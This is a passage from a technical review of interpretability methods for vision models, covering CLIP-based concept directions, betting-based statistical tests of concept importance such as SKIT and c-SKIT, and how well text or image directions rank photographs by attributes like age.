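Each column of B corresponds to one phrase and is a direction in the classifier's own activation space. For a new image, the method holds B fixed and estimates how much of each direction the image's activations contain. Like LG-CAV, it takes only similarity scores from CLIP, but it fits all the phrases together, dividing the activations among them.

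Akash and colleagues measured how quickly the prediction returned as they added the most important concepts (insertion), and how quickly it failed as they removed them (deletion). Higher is better for both. They compared the method with up to three others that find directions without names:

| Classifier and images | Insertion | Deletion | Best deletion score among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
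| ResNet34, ImageNet | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| ResNet50, scenes | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| DenseNet-121, retinas | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXt, skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.418 | 0.366 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.02 | not tested |

When the method also learned S, without CLIP's scores, deletion on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, while insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942. CLIP's scores therefore led to directions that matter more to the prediction. This doesn't show that the names are right. A direction that carries a large share of the activations will score well on deletion whatever it's called, and the estimated amounts for a new image need not match CLIP's scores for the phrase. Repeating the experiment with the phrases of another class would show how much the words contribute.

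In the skin lesion images, most of the concepts were on the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin, so removing them left the pigment pattern inside the lesion, which the classifier apparently used. The vision transformer's low deletion score is partly an artefact, because the network predicts from a separate summary vector that the deletion didn't alter. But its maps were also poor. The one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

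Language-anchored decomposition can't produce a result like "sausage" for a ship unless the language model generates that phrase. All 25 phrases for a class are meant to describe it, so the explanation will look sensible even if the classifier relies on a watermark. The watermark's effect would be spread over the phrases that happen to coincide with it. Canizales and colleagues' general vocabulary can reveal an unexpected dependence, but it also produces many strange words that need checking. Adding a few unrelated phrases to each class's 25 would be a simple way to test whether language-anchored decomposition gives weight only to concepts that the classifier uses.

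## Statistical tests of concept importance with controlled false positives

A list of a classifier's most important concepts has a top entry even if none of the concepts matter. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant concepts separately and each has a 5% chance of looking important, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. This is a practical worry because the explanations produced by Canizales and colleagues include words such as "fairy" and "sausage". TCAV's significance test doesn't help, because it compares many refits of a concept vector, and a text direction is the same every time.

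Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, call a concept important if the class score depends statistically on the concept's strength. They proposed tests for this that limit the probability of reporting a dependence that doesn't exist.

### Three definitions of importance

For a randomly drawn image, let H be its embedding, Ŷ the classifier's score for one class, and A_j = c_j·H the strength of concept j, with both vectors at length one. Two quantities are independent, written ⫫, if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Teneggi and Sulam define importance by three null hypotheses, each of which states that the concept is unimportant:

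$$\begin{aligned}\text{over a population}&:\quad \hat Y\perp\!\!\!\perp A_j\\ \text{over a population, given the other concepts}&:\quad \hat Y\perp\!\!\!\perp A_j\mid A_{-j}\\ \text{for one image, given a set } S \text{ of other concepts}&:\quad \hat Y_{S\cup\{j\}}\overset{d}{=}\hat Y_S\end{aligned}$$

A₋ⱼ stands for the strengths of all the other concepts on the analyst's list. In the last line, Ŷ_S is the score of a random embedding whose strengths for the concepts in S match the image's. The equals sign means the two scores have the same distribution.

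Suppose a "sheep" score depends only on the strength of "grass" and rises with it, and that "green" is usually strong when "grass" is. Both concepts are important over a population, because a strong "green" also predicts a high sheep score. Only "grass" is important given the other concepts, because "green" adds no information about the score once the strength of "grass" is known.

For a single photograph of a sheep in a field, whether "green" counts as important depends on S, the set of concepts already fixed. If S contains "grass", also fixing "green" doesn't change the sheep scores. If S contains only "sky", fixing "green" at a high value makes grass more likely and raises the sheep scores, so "green" counts as important.

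Conditioning on the whole list can also hide a concept that matters. If the list contains both "grass" and "lawn", and their strengths are nearly the same in every image, neither adds much information beyond the other, so a test may not identify either as important.

### Testing by betting

A conventional test collects all the data first and then computes a p-value. Teneggi and Sulam use testing by betting, in which an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis as the images arrive. After bet t the wealth is

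$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,(1+v_t\kappa_t),\qquad K_0=1$$

The bettor chooses the fraction v_t before seeing the result. The payoff κ_t lies between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff averages zero regardless of earlier results, so the bet is fair. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α (20 for α = 0.05), where α is the false positive rate the analyst will accept.

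With a constant fraction of 0.5, four bets might go as follows:

| Bet | Payoff | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.04 |

If every later payoff were 0.6, the wealth would pass 20 on the 13th bet. If the null hypothesis were true, payoffs of 0.6 and −0.6 would be equally likely. They would multiply the wealth by 1.3 and 0.7, which average 1, so the expected wealth would stay at 1.

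The threshold of 20 works because fair bets keep the expected wealth at 1. If a bettor has probability p of reaching 20 and stops there, the expected wealth is at least 20p, so p can be at most 1/20. This is an instance of Ville's inequality. The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The analyst can check it after every image and stop at any point without raising the false positive rate. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly would raise that rate.

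Betting a constant fraction of the wealth can lose nearly all of it even when the null hypothesis is false, so Teneggi and Sulam start the fraction at zero and adjust it after each bet according to the payoffs so far.

### How SKIT, c-SKIT and x-SKIT place their bets

All three tests compare a real observation D with a counterpart D̃ built so that the two are interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. The payoff is

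$$\kappa_t=\tanh\big(\rho_t(D)-\rho_t(\tilde D)\big)$$

The function ρ_t uses only past data and measures how much more an observation resembles earlier real observations than earlier counterparts. Swapping D and D̃ reverses the sign of the payoff, so under the null hypothesis a win and a loss of the same size are equally likely.

SKIT, the sequential kernelized independence test, comes from earlier work in statistics. It tests a concept's importance over a population by taking two images at a time and swapping their concept strengths. Suppose one image has a truck score of 0.9 and a "wheels" strength of 0.3, and the next has 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). If truck scores and "wheels" strengths tend to rise together, the real pairs look more like past pairs than the swapped ones do, and the bettor wins.

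Teneggi and Sulam added the other two tests. The conditional version, c-SKIT, keeps an image's class score and its other concept strengths, and replaces the strength of concept j with a plausible value given those others. To find one, it gives every image i in a reference set a weight w_i that falls as its other strengths get further from the current image's. It then picks an image with probability proportional to its weight, and takes that image's strength for j plus a little random noise. The rate at which the weights fall determines how many images effectively take part:

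$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

They set this number to 2,000 in the experiments where they estimated the strengths' distribution this way.

For a single image, x-SKIT draws two embeddings per bet, one that matches the image's strengths for the concepts in S and one that also matches its strength for j. To get each embedding, it draws values for the remaining concepts and finds the reference image with the closest strengths. It then runs the classifier's head on that image's embedding. Every embedding comes from a real photograph, which avoids the artificial embeddings that erasure produces. But the test uses only the concept strengths of the image being explained, so two photographs with the same strengths get the same explanation for "truck", even if the classifier recognises a truck in only one of them.

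### From rejection times to a ranking

The number of images a test needs before it rejects is its rejection time, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by it, with the fastest first. Suppose the payoffs have mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is small and the bettor uses the best constant fraction, rejection takes roughly

$$T\approx\ln\!\left(\frac1\alpha\right)\cdot\frac{2(\sigma^2+\mu^2)}{\mu^2}$$

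images or pairs of images. At α = 0.05 this is about 156 bets if μ is 0.2σ and about 605 if μ is 0.1σ, so halving the effect makes the test take nearly four times as long.

The guarantee on false positives doesn't extend to this order. Teneggi and Sulam describe guarantees on rejection times as an open question, and the times also depend on the kind of bet. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds on data about HIV mutations and drug resistance. For a mutation with a small effect, most bets based on swapping led to rejection, while one based on an estimated probability model never did.

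Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold to control errors over a whole list of concepts. With m concepts, the first one selected must reach a wealth of m/α, the second m/(2α), and so on. For 20 concepts at α = 0.05, the thresholds are 400, 200, 133 and so on, down to 20 for the last. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected concepts that are false positives, to 5%.

### Results with known and unknown answers

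Teneggi and Sulam checked the tests on two artificial datasets where the correct answers were known. On numbers drawn from known distributions, all three tests kept false positives within the 5% limit, and they rejected the null hypothesis faster as the dependence grew. On images of coloured digits, the tests again stayed within the limit, but with only 100 images c-SKIT ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one. Teneggi and Sulam drew replacement values from the exact conditional distributions in both checks, so the results don't cover the approximate sampler that c-SKIT needs for photographs.

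For photographs, Teneggi and Sulam tested eight models that place images and texts in one space, including three versions of CLIP. They used each model as its own zero-shot classifier, with "A photo of a" and the class name as the prompt, so they needed no alignment map. The concept directions came from the model's text encoder, except in the experiment on birds. They don't mention a neutral prompt. The modality gap matters less for these tests than for ordering two concepts, because adding a constant to every strength doesn't affect independence.

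On AwA2 they took the ten animals that the models classified best, with 20 attributes for each: the ten most frequent and ten that the animal lacks. They compared the tests with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), a linear classifier trained on the concept strengths. Each method's ten highest-ranked attributes counted as its answer:

| Method | F1 against the attribute list | Agreement between models' rankings |
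|---|---|---|
| SKIT | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| c-SKIT | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| PCBM | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Agreement is a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical. F1 combines precision and recall, and because the selected and correct sets each contain ten attributes, it equals the share of correct picks. Ten attributes drawn at random would score 0.50 on average, or 5 correct picks, while c-SKIT found 5.7.

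The key itself is doubtful, because an absent attribute can matter to a classifier. The lack of a long neck, for example, helps separate a horse from a giraffe, and these tests detect effects in either direction. The published list also gives dalmatians the same 20 attributes as elephants and marks tusks as present, so either the list or a tenth of the key is wrong.

On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily separated classes, agreement between the models' rankings was 0.51 for SKIT, 0.54 for c-SKIT and 0.45 for PCBM. Teneggi and Sulam suggest that the dependence between concepts and predictions is similar across the models. Shared errors would also produce agreement, for example if several text encoders confused "wheels" with vehicles in the same way.

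The best results came from x-SKIT on 100 bird photographs from CUB. With one other concept held fixed, it reached an F1 of 0.93 and an agreement of 0.81. This test used people's labels instead of text directions, so it doesn't measure whether those directions work. On Imagenette, where the concept strengths came from text, agreement was 0.59.

The design also made the bird experiment easy. For each photograph, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven attributes the bird had, chosen because they were unusually common in its species, and seven random ones it lacked. If 5% of birds have an attribute, restricting the reference images to birds without it removes only 5% of them and barely changes the distribution of scores. Restricting them to birds with it leaves only that 5%, many of them from the right species. Any accurate classifier would therefore show a larger effect for the attributes that were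 present.

They counted an attribute as important if the test rejected in more than 5% of 100 runs, each with a randomly chosen set S, and called this rule statistically valid. If each run had a 5% chance of a false rejection and the runs were independent, an unimportant attribute would pass the rule 38% of the time. The real rate may be much lower, because betting tests often make fewer false rejections than their limit allows, but the 5% guarantee applies only to a single run. When each run holds only one of 13 other concepts fixed, a correlated concept such as "green" would also usually count as important, because S would contain "grass" in only one run out of 13 on average.

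### What a rejection shows

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the class score depends on the strength along a particular direction in the images tested, but not that the direction represents the concept it is named after. If the "wheels" direction responds to trucks in general, SKIT will still correctly detect that the truck score depends on it, and testing more images will only strengthen the evidence for that dependence. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that a model may represent a user's concepts badly.

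A model's output can also depend statistically on a concept that the model doesn't use. Even if a linear head has zero sensitivity to "sky", SKIT will reject independence if the features the head uses tend to be strong in the same images as "sky". Teneggi and Sulam prove that for a linear head on an embedding with at least three dimensions, independence and zero sensitivity don't imply each other. They present this as a reason to test for dependence, but the sensitivity or an edited photograph is better suited to finding out what would happen if the sky changed.

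Conditioning on the other concepts removes some of the indirect links between a concept's strength and the model's score, but not all of them. Twenty concepts span at most 20 of the 768 dimensions in one of the CLIP models, and the remaining dimensions can still link the strength to the score. With a linear head, c-SKIT would test whether the concept's own coefficient is zero only if the listed concepts' strengths completely determined the score.

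The experiment with coloured digits illustrates the difference. Teneggi and Sulam trained a ResNet18 to count the digits in images where the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. When an image contained orange threes, x-SKIT identified the green fives as important for the predicted number of red threes. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction highlighted only the red threes, and Teneggi and Sulam conclude that such maps can mislead users. But the network counts red threes with over 99% accuracy, which it could do without using the green fives. Painting over the fives would show whether it uses them, and the predicted count would probably stay the same. The dependence is real, but it may come entirely from how they generated the images.

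Statistical dependence is also very common in this setting because the class score and the concept strengths are all computed from the same embedding. Teneggi and Sulam note in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the conference version, that most AwA2 concepts had rejection rates above 5%, so they scored the ten highest-ranked attributes instead of all the significant ones. The animal lacks half the attributes on each list.

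*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter comparison for cases like this, against a network with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Correcting for the number of tests, as controlling the false discovery rate does here, removes that kind of error. It doesn't remove effects that are larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. For SKIT, an analyst could check whether the test for "wheels" rejects sooner with the real head than with a random one, or sooner than tests for random directions added to the list of concepts. Teneggi and Sulam report neither control. They also don't compare their rankings with the cosine between each concept's text and the class prompt, which requires no images.

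### When the conditional sampler is wrong

The false-positive guarantee for c-SKIT assumes that the replacement strengths come from the true distribution given the other concepts. An effective 2,000 reference images approximate that distribution only coarsely. Imagenette has 9,469 training images in ten classes, so 2,000 is more than two classes' worth. The replacement "wheels" strength for a truck may therefore come from an image of another class, and the test can reject because the real strength fits the truck's class better. The function ρ_t learns any difference between real and replacement strengths, including differences caused by the sampler's mistakes, so testing on more images could make false positives more likely.

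Reyero-Lobo and colleagues derived a limit on this inflation for bets on a predictive model's losses with and without the real value of a feature. Leaving out a term for rare failures of their assumptions, it is

$$P(\text{false positive})\le\alpha\,\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n b_n\Big)$$

Here λ is the size of the bet, a_n is the sampler's error at step n, and b_n is how much the predictive model still relies on the irrelevant feature. With λ = 0.5 and a product a_n b_n of 0.005 at every step, the limit rises from 5% to 14% after 400 images and to 37% after 800. The product can shrink quickly in their setting, because the predictive model stops relying on an irrelevant feature as it learns from more data. On the HIV data, none of their tests rejected the null hypothesis for a mutation with no effect, although they had to estimate the sampler. The kernel comparison in c-SKIT has no predictive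 model, so it lacks this second protection.

Even a perfect sampler would condition on the strength of "grass" and not on the grass in the picture. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, studied what happens when a test replaces a text or an image with an embedding of it. If X and Y are independent given the original, the correlation that remains after adjusting for the embedding is

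$$\rho=|\lambda|\sqrt{R_X^2\,R_Y^2}$$

R²_X is the share of the remaining variation in X that the original would still explain, R²_Y is the same share for Y, and λ is now the correlation between the two parts that the embedding missed. Let X be the strength of "green" and Y the sheep score. If the "grass" strength misses enough about the real grass to make both shares 0.2, and the missed parts are perfectly correlated, then ρ = 0.2. An ordinary correlation test would detect this correlation in about 80% of samples of 200 images, and "green" would seem to matter beyond the grass.

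Thams and Lundborg also used a language model to generate text for which the null hypothesis held exactly. Every embedding they tried biased the test, including the generating model's own internal states. Their corrected test stays valid if the analyst specifies an upper limit for the square root in the formula. Data can show that the limit is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough.

A related method can test hundreds of features at once. It makes a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without using the output, and selects the features that predict the output clearly better than their copies. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to 512 features that another network had extracted from a small language model. It selected 129 as relevant to the sentiment of a text, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. An analyst could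 do the same with a long list of text directions. But *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that knockoffs must meet a stronger condition than c-SKIT's replacements, because swapping any group of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar approximated the features with a normal distribution, so whether the 10% target holds depends on how accurate that approximation is.

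## Ordering images along one attribute

A statistical test can show that a class score depends on the strength of "old" without showing that a higher strength means an older person. Researchers can check whether it does by sorting photographs of faces by concept strength and comparing the order with the people's ages. This orders many images by one attribute, whereas Con_spec's ordering predicate compares two concepts within one image. The natural direction to try is the text embedding of "old person" minus that of "young person". A regression on photographs labelled with age provides a benchmark for how well a straight direction in the same embedding can order them.

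### Rank axes and their reference points

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call a direction v a rank axis for an attribute A if images always fall along it in the attribute's order:

$$A(x_1)\ge A(x_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ v\cdot f(x_1)\ge v\cdot f(x_2)$$

Real embeddings rarely satisfy this for every pair of images, so they measure how closely the two orders agree, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between image i's true rank and its rank along the axis, then for n images without ties

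$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Swapping the middle two of four images gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. As a rough guide, if the attribute and the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means that the axis puts about 65% of pairs in the right order, and 0.79 means about 80%.

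Sonthalia and colleagues fitted each axis by linear regression on training images and tested it on others. They used seven encoders, three of them CLIP models, and nine datasets covering seven attributes. For comparison, they ran the same regression on encoders with random weights, trained a small nonlinear network on the original embeddings, and retrained the encoders themselves. These are some of the correlations, averaged over the seven encoders:

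| Attribute (dataset) | Random weights | Linear axis | Nonlinear | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Aesthetic rating (AVA) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Decade of photograph (HCI) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Head pitch (nodding) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head yaw (turning) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
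| Head roll (tilting sideways) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For most attributes, the nonlinear network barely improves on the linear axis, so nearly all the order it can recover from the embedding lies along a straight line. A correlation of 0.4 can be unimpressive, since the random encoders reach it for pitch without having learned anything. Retraining isn't a strict upper limit. It did worse than the linear axis on ShanghaiTech-B, perhaps because that dataset has only 400 training images.

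The CLIP models did best on age, aesthetics, recency and pitch, but scored poorly on yaw and roll, for different reasons. For roll, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.02 with a linear axis, 0.17 with the nonlinear network and 0.85 after retraining. The architecture can therefore learn tilt from the images, but CLIP's embedding contains little information about it. For yaw, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 0.12 with a linear axis and 0.53 with the nonlinear network, so its embedding contains some of the order, but not along a straight line.

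Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an attribute's score depends on how much it varied in the training data. Captions may also affect it, because they seldom mention which way a head leans. Visual Concept Ranking, which also relies on CLIP, failed on left versus right. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, reached 0.80 for yaw and 0.51 for roll. But another image-only encoder scored just 0.31 for yaw, so captions can't be the whole explanation. The head-pose results are also less certain than one would expect from 4,531 test images, because those images come from only six videos.

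### Axes from a few labels or two photographs

A good axis doesn't require a fully labelled dataset. On Adience, about 1,000 of the more than 11,000 training images were enough to close 95% of the gap between the random encoder and the full regression. On AVA, 8,000 to 16,000 of 230,000 images were enough, depending on the CLIP model.

With even fewer images, it works better to choose extreme examples than to label random ones. Sonthalia and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a few images from each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other:

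$$v=\frac{\bar f_{\text{high}}-\bar f_{\text{low}}}{\|\bar f_{\text{high}}-\bar f_{\text{low}}\|}$$

A direction can also be found by subtracting the embeddings of images from opposite ends of an attribute's range, as is done with text prompts. On Adience, using one photograph from each end gave a correlation of about 0.75, while regression on a similarly small labelled sample scored close to zero. Extreme examples did at least as well as regression on labelled ones up to about 1,000 images.

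Axes fitted to images also pick up other things that vary with the attribute in a particular dataset. An age axis fitted to the faces in Adience scored 0.91 there but 0.68 on UTKFace, another set of faces. An age axis fitted to UTKFace scored 0.81 there but 0.55 on Adience. The cosine similarity between the two axes was only 0.36. An axis fitted to aesthetic ratings in AVA had a correlation of 0.49 with crowd size in ShanghaiTech-B, slightly higher than its 0.45 with image quality ratings in KonIQ-10k. A successful regression therefore shows that a direction follows the attribute in that dataset, but the direction may also reflect other things.

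### What the text directions recovered

Sonthalia and colleagues then looked for the axes using text alone. They used a GPT model to generate 500 single prompts and 100 pairs of prompts, with each pair describing the two ends of an attribute. The table gives the results for all the datasets. The linear scores match the averages for the three CLIP models.

| Attribute (dataset) | Linear regression on images | One prompt | Text difference |
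|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.817 | 0.577 | 0.600 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.917 | 0.670 | 0.782 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.867 | 0.523 | 0.315 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.763 | 0.487 | 0.242 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.535 |
| Head pitch | 0.887 | 0.520 | 0.617 |
| Head yaw | 0.307 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Head roll | 0.057 | −0.070 | −0.010 |
| Aesthetic rating (AVA) | 0.720 | 0.367 | 0.410 |
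| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.817 | 0.103 | 0.547 |
| Decade of photograph (HCI) | 0.790 | 0.190 | 0.449 |

Text always did worse than regression. It came closest to regression on Adience, where the text difference did about as well as two extreme photographs. Adience includes children, which probably makes it easier than UTKFace, where the ages tested run from 21 to 60.

When regression succeeds and text fails, the problem is the text direction. For example, a straight direction in CLIP's embedding orders photographs by decade with a correlation of 0.79, but an analyst who tried only prompts might conclude that CLIP barely encodes when a photograph was taken. When both fail, as for roll, the embedding has no linear order for the attribute, so better wording won't help. When both succeed, the text direction follows the attribute in those images, but it may also include something that varies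 with the attribute, as the image axes do. None of these outcomes shows whether a classifier uses the attribute.

The gap probably overstates how much the text is at fault, because regression can fit peculiarities of the dataset it is tested on. An image axis fitted on another dataset is a fairer comparison. Text differences did better than these transferred axes on Adience (0.78 against 0.55) and on both aesthetics datasets (0.55 against 0.45 on KonIQ-10k, and 0.41 against 0.28 on AVA), but worse on UTKFace (0.60 against 0.68). For crowds, the transferred axes usually did better. The transfer scores seem to come from a single encoder, so small differences mean little, and the two aesthetics datasets don't measure quite the same thing.

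The text scores may also overstate how well text prompts work. Sonthalia and colleagues describe a search for good prompts, but don't say which images they used to choose them. They probably used labelled images outside the test set, because the best of 500 prompts on the test images would be unlikely to have a negative correlation, as the chosen prompt does for roll. An analyst without labels would have to guess which prompt to use.

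### Why subtraction helps with age but not with crowds

For an image embedding u and two prompt embeddings q₁ and q₂, the text difference gives the score u·q₁ − u·q₂. Suppose a photograph of an old man scores 0.24 for "old person" and 0.23 for "young person", while a sharper portrait of a student scores 0.25 and 0.27. Ranking by "old person" alone would place the student as older. The difference is 0.01 for the man and −0.02 for the student, which orders them correctly because the subtraction removes what makes the portrait match any prompt about a person.

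In Con_spec, only the scaling could change an ordering. When many images are ordered along one attribute, the subtraction can change the order because u·q₂ varies from image to image. The scaling leaves the order unchanged because it multiplies every score by the same number.

A constant modality gap can't change the order of images along the difference between two text embeddings, q₁ − q₂. Any offset shared by all texts cancels in the difference, and an offset shared by all images adds the same amount to every image's score. A single prompt keeps the component common to all texts, and images may match that component to different degrees, which could be why the result on KonIQ-10k rose from 0.103 to 0.547 with a second prompt.

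CLIP-IQA, an existing method for rating images, provides a check on these results. It compares an image with "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and applies a softmax to the two scores. The softmax rises with the difference between the scores, so the method ranks images exactly as a text difference does. *Ranking-Aware Adapter for Text-Driven Image Ordering with CLIP* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists its correlation on AVA as 0.415, almost the same as the 0.410 that Sonthalia and colleagues found. The paper also lists the method's scores for simpler properties, which were 0.49 for colourfulness, 0.44 for brightness and 0.21 for contrast.

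Sonthalia and colleagues say that the text difference improves on single prompts, but it did worse than single prompts on all three crowd datasets. One possible reason is that the second prompt describes a scene with few people or none, and these datasets don't contain such scenes. Every picture in UCF-QNRF, for example, shows at least 49 people. The direction from an empty square to a crowd may differ from the direction from 500 people to 5,000. Subtracting the second prompt worsened results least on ShanghaiTech-B, which has the smallest crowds.

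The poor result for recency may have a similar cause. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, embedded a sentence for each year from 1700 to 2024 and found that the embeddings follow a curve in chronological order. A straight line between two points on that curve can miss the direction in which the embeddings change between them. But curvature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because projecting CLIP's embeddings of the year sentences onto a single dimension still ordered them with a correlation of 0.96. Years within a shorter period could still be poorly ordered despite that high overall correlation, and the photographs in HCI span only the 1930s to the 1970s.

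Tekaya and colleagues dated pictures of objects such as cars and phones by fitting a smooth curve through the year sentences and assigning each picture to the nearest point on it. CLIP's average error was 8.8 years with this method, compared with 9.5 when choosing the most similar sentence. The two methods were practically tied for EVA-CLIP, a related model. The wording of the prompt mattered far more. In one comparison, CLIP's error was 48 years when the prompt was only the year, and 9 years when "Was built in the year" came before it.

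### Text axes in multimodal language models

*Zero-Shot Rankability* (2026) repeats the test on multimodal language models. In their embeddings, a text-derived axis reached 90% of the supervised linear axis's performance, compared with 61% for models like CLIP. The 61% is close to the earlier results, in which text differences averaged 59% of the linear score over the eight datasets that don't involve head pose.

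The paper attributes the gain to a smaller modality gap and to embeddings that depend on the prompt. A multimodal language model can process an instruction about age together with the photograph, so its embedding may already emphasise age before anyone looks for an axis. CLIP computes the image embedding from the image alone. The gain therefore isn't evidence of better text directions for CLIP.

*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that the prompt matters. Li, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the internal states of three multimodal models. The probes' correlation with the decade of a photograph was 0.55 to 0.59 with a neutral prompt and 0.77 to 0.84 with a prompt that described the scale. But a model's internal states can contain a clear order that its answers barely reflect. When four such models had to state the category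 as a digit, their answers were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes.

### Training CLIP to rank

Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, tested whether the difference between two image embeddings pointed towards the embedding of a sentence such as "The first image is larger". CLIP was right 52% to 55% of the time on four datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training the text encoder on about 560,000 descriptions of differences between photographs raised accuracy to between 59% and 68%.

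The image embeddings stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the text. Training on ordinary captions of the same photographs had almost no effect. But CLIP's training data contains few captions that compare two images, so its poor initial score is weak evidence about how well differences between text embeddings work. One task was to tell yellow flowers from blue ones, and subtracting "a blue flower" from "a yellow flower" might have done much better than a comparative sentence. Sam and colleagues don't report that comparison.

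Yu and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and train an adapter, a small network that works on its outputs. The user gives one instruction, such as "sort images by the person's age group." The adapter takes CLIP's separate vectors for 100 patches of the image and combines them with those for the words of the instruction. One part then predicts a score s_i for each image, and another predicts a lead O_ij of image i over image j. With y for the true values, the training loss is

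$$L=0.2\,L_{\mathrm{reg}}(s,y)+\sum_{y_i>y_j}\max(0,\,1-O_{ij})$$

The first term penalises errors in the scores. The second is zero only if each image scores at least 1 higher than every image with a lower true value.

The adapter reduced the average error of CLIP without training from 0.80 age groups to 0.36 on Adience, and from 1.48 decades to 0.32 on HCI. Much of the improvement comes from the labels, since Sonthalia and colleagues got errors of 0.48 on Adience and 0.64 on HCI with linear regression on CLIP's ordinary image embedding. On AVA, the regression's correlation of 0.749 matched the adapter's 0.747. The adapter's additional gain on HCI may come from the patches, which keep details that the single embedding loses, or from its nonlinear layers.

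The adapter is useful for sorting photographs, but it produces a score rather than a direction in CLIP's embedding, so it can't replace a text vector in methods that measure sensitivity along a concept direction or erase that direction. For an attribute like recency, an axis fitted to labelled photographs, or to a few from each end of the scale, would work better in those methods.

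## What else a text direction picks up

The difference between two text embeddings can rank photographs correctly by an attribute and still contain more than that attribute. Subtracting the embedding of "a car" from that of "a green car" isolates green only if the word adds roughly the same vector to every phrase. Researchers have measured how far this holds in CLIP, and what happens when a prompt names two objects, contains a "not", or has to match an image embedding directly.

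### Composite phrases as sums of "ideal words"

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "green car" is close to a sum, with one part for the attribute and one for the object. They embedded every combination of a list of attributes and a list of objects, and found the nearest set of vectors with the form

$$\tilde u_{a,o}=u_0+u_a+u_o$$

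In the solution, u₀ is the average of all the embeddings, and u_a is the average embedding of the phrases that contain attribute a, minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call u_a and u_o "ideal words", since they are generally not the embedding of any real text. They prove that embeddings have this form exactly when the difference between two phrases doesn't depend on what the phrases share. "Green car" minus "red car" then equals "green house" minus "red house". An analyst who uses one text difference for every kind of image is assuming this.

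Ideal words worked better than the adjectives' own prompts for identifying adjectives in images. On MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with 115 adjectives and 245 objects, ideal words gave the right adjective for 21.4% of test images, compared with 19.3% for prompts like "image of a green object". On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, the figures were 19.2% and 10.3%. CounTEX builds its colour and texture directions from prompts like these, with "object" as the noun, so averaging over real nouns might improve them. The ideal words for one kind of attribute sum to zero, so the direction for "green" would still represent green relative to the other colours the analyst included.

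The appendix to *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) measures how closely ideal words approximate phrase embeddings. For MIT-States, the average squared distance between a phrase's embedding and its approximation was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between pairs of phrases. The total variance of the phrases is half of 0.78, so ideal words would account for about 41% of it. But for an untrained encoder on UT Zappos, the same calculation implies that the approximation is worse than using the average embedding alone, which is impossible. The table may therefore list unsquared distances, in which case the share for MIT-States would be about 83%.

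Some of the additive structure also comes from the wording. Phrases that repeat the same words formed roughly parallel patterns even in an encoder with random weights. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words, the pattern appeared only after training.

The approximation fails where words change each other's meaning. It fit worse for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" or "big apple". Trager and colleagues fed ideal words to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder. The generator drew green-coloured houses when they computed "green" from four different objects and added it to "house", but the pictures looked more like greenhouses when they computed "green" from "house" alone and amplified it. They could add contexts such as "on the beach" in the same way, but "underwater" and "in a volcano" gave poor images.

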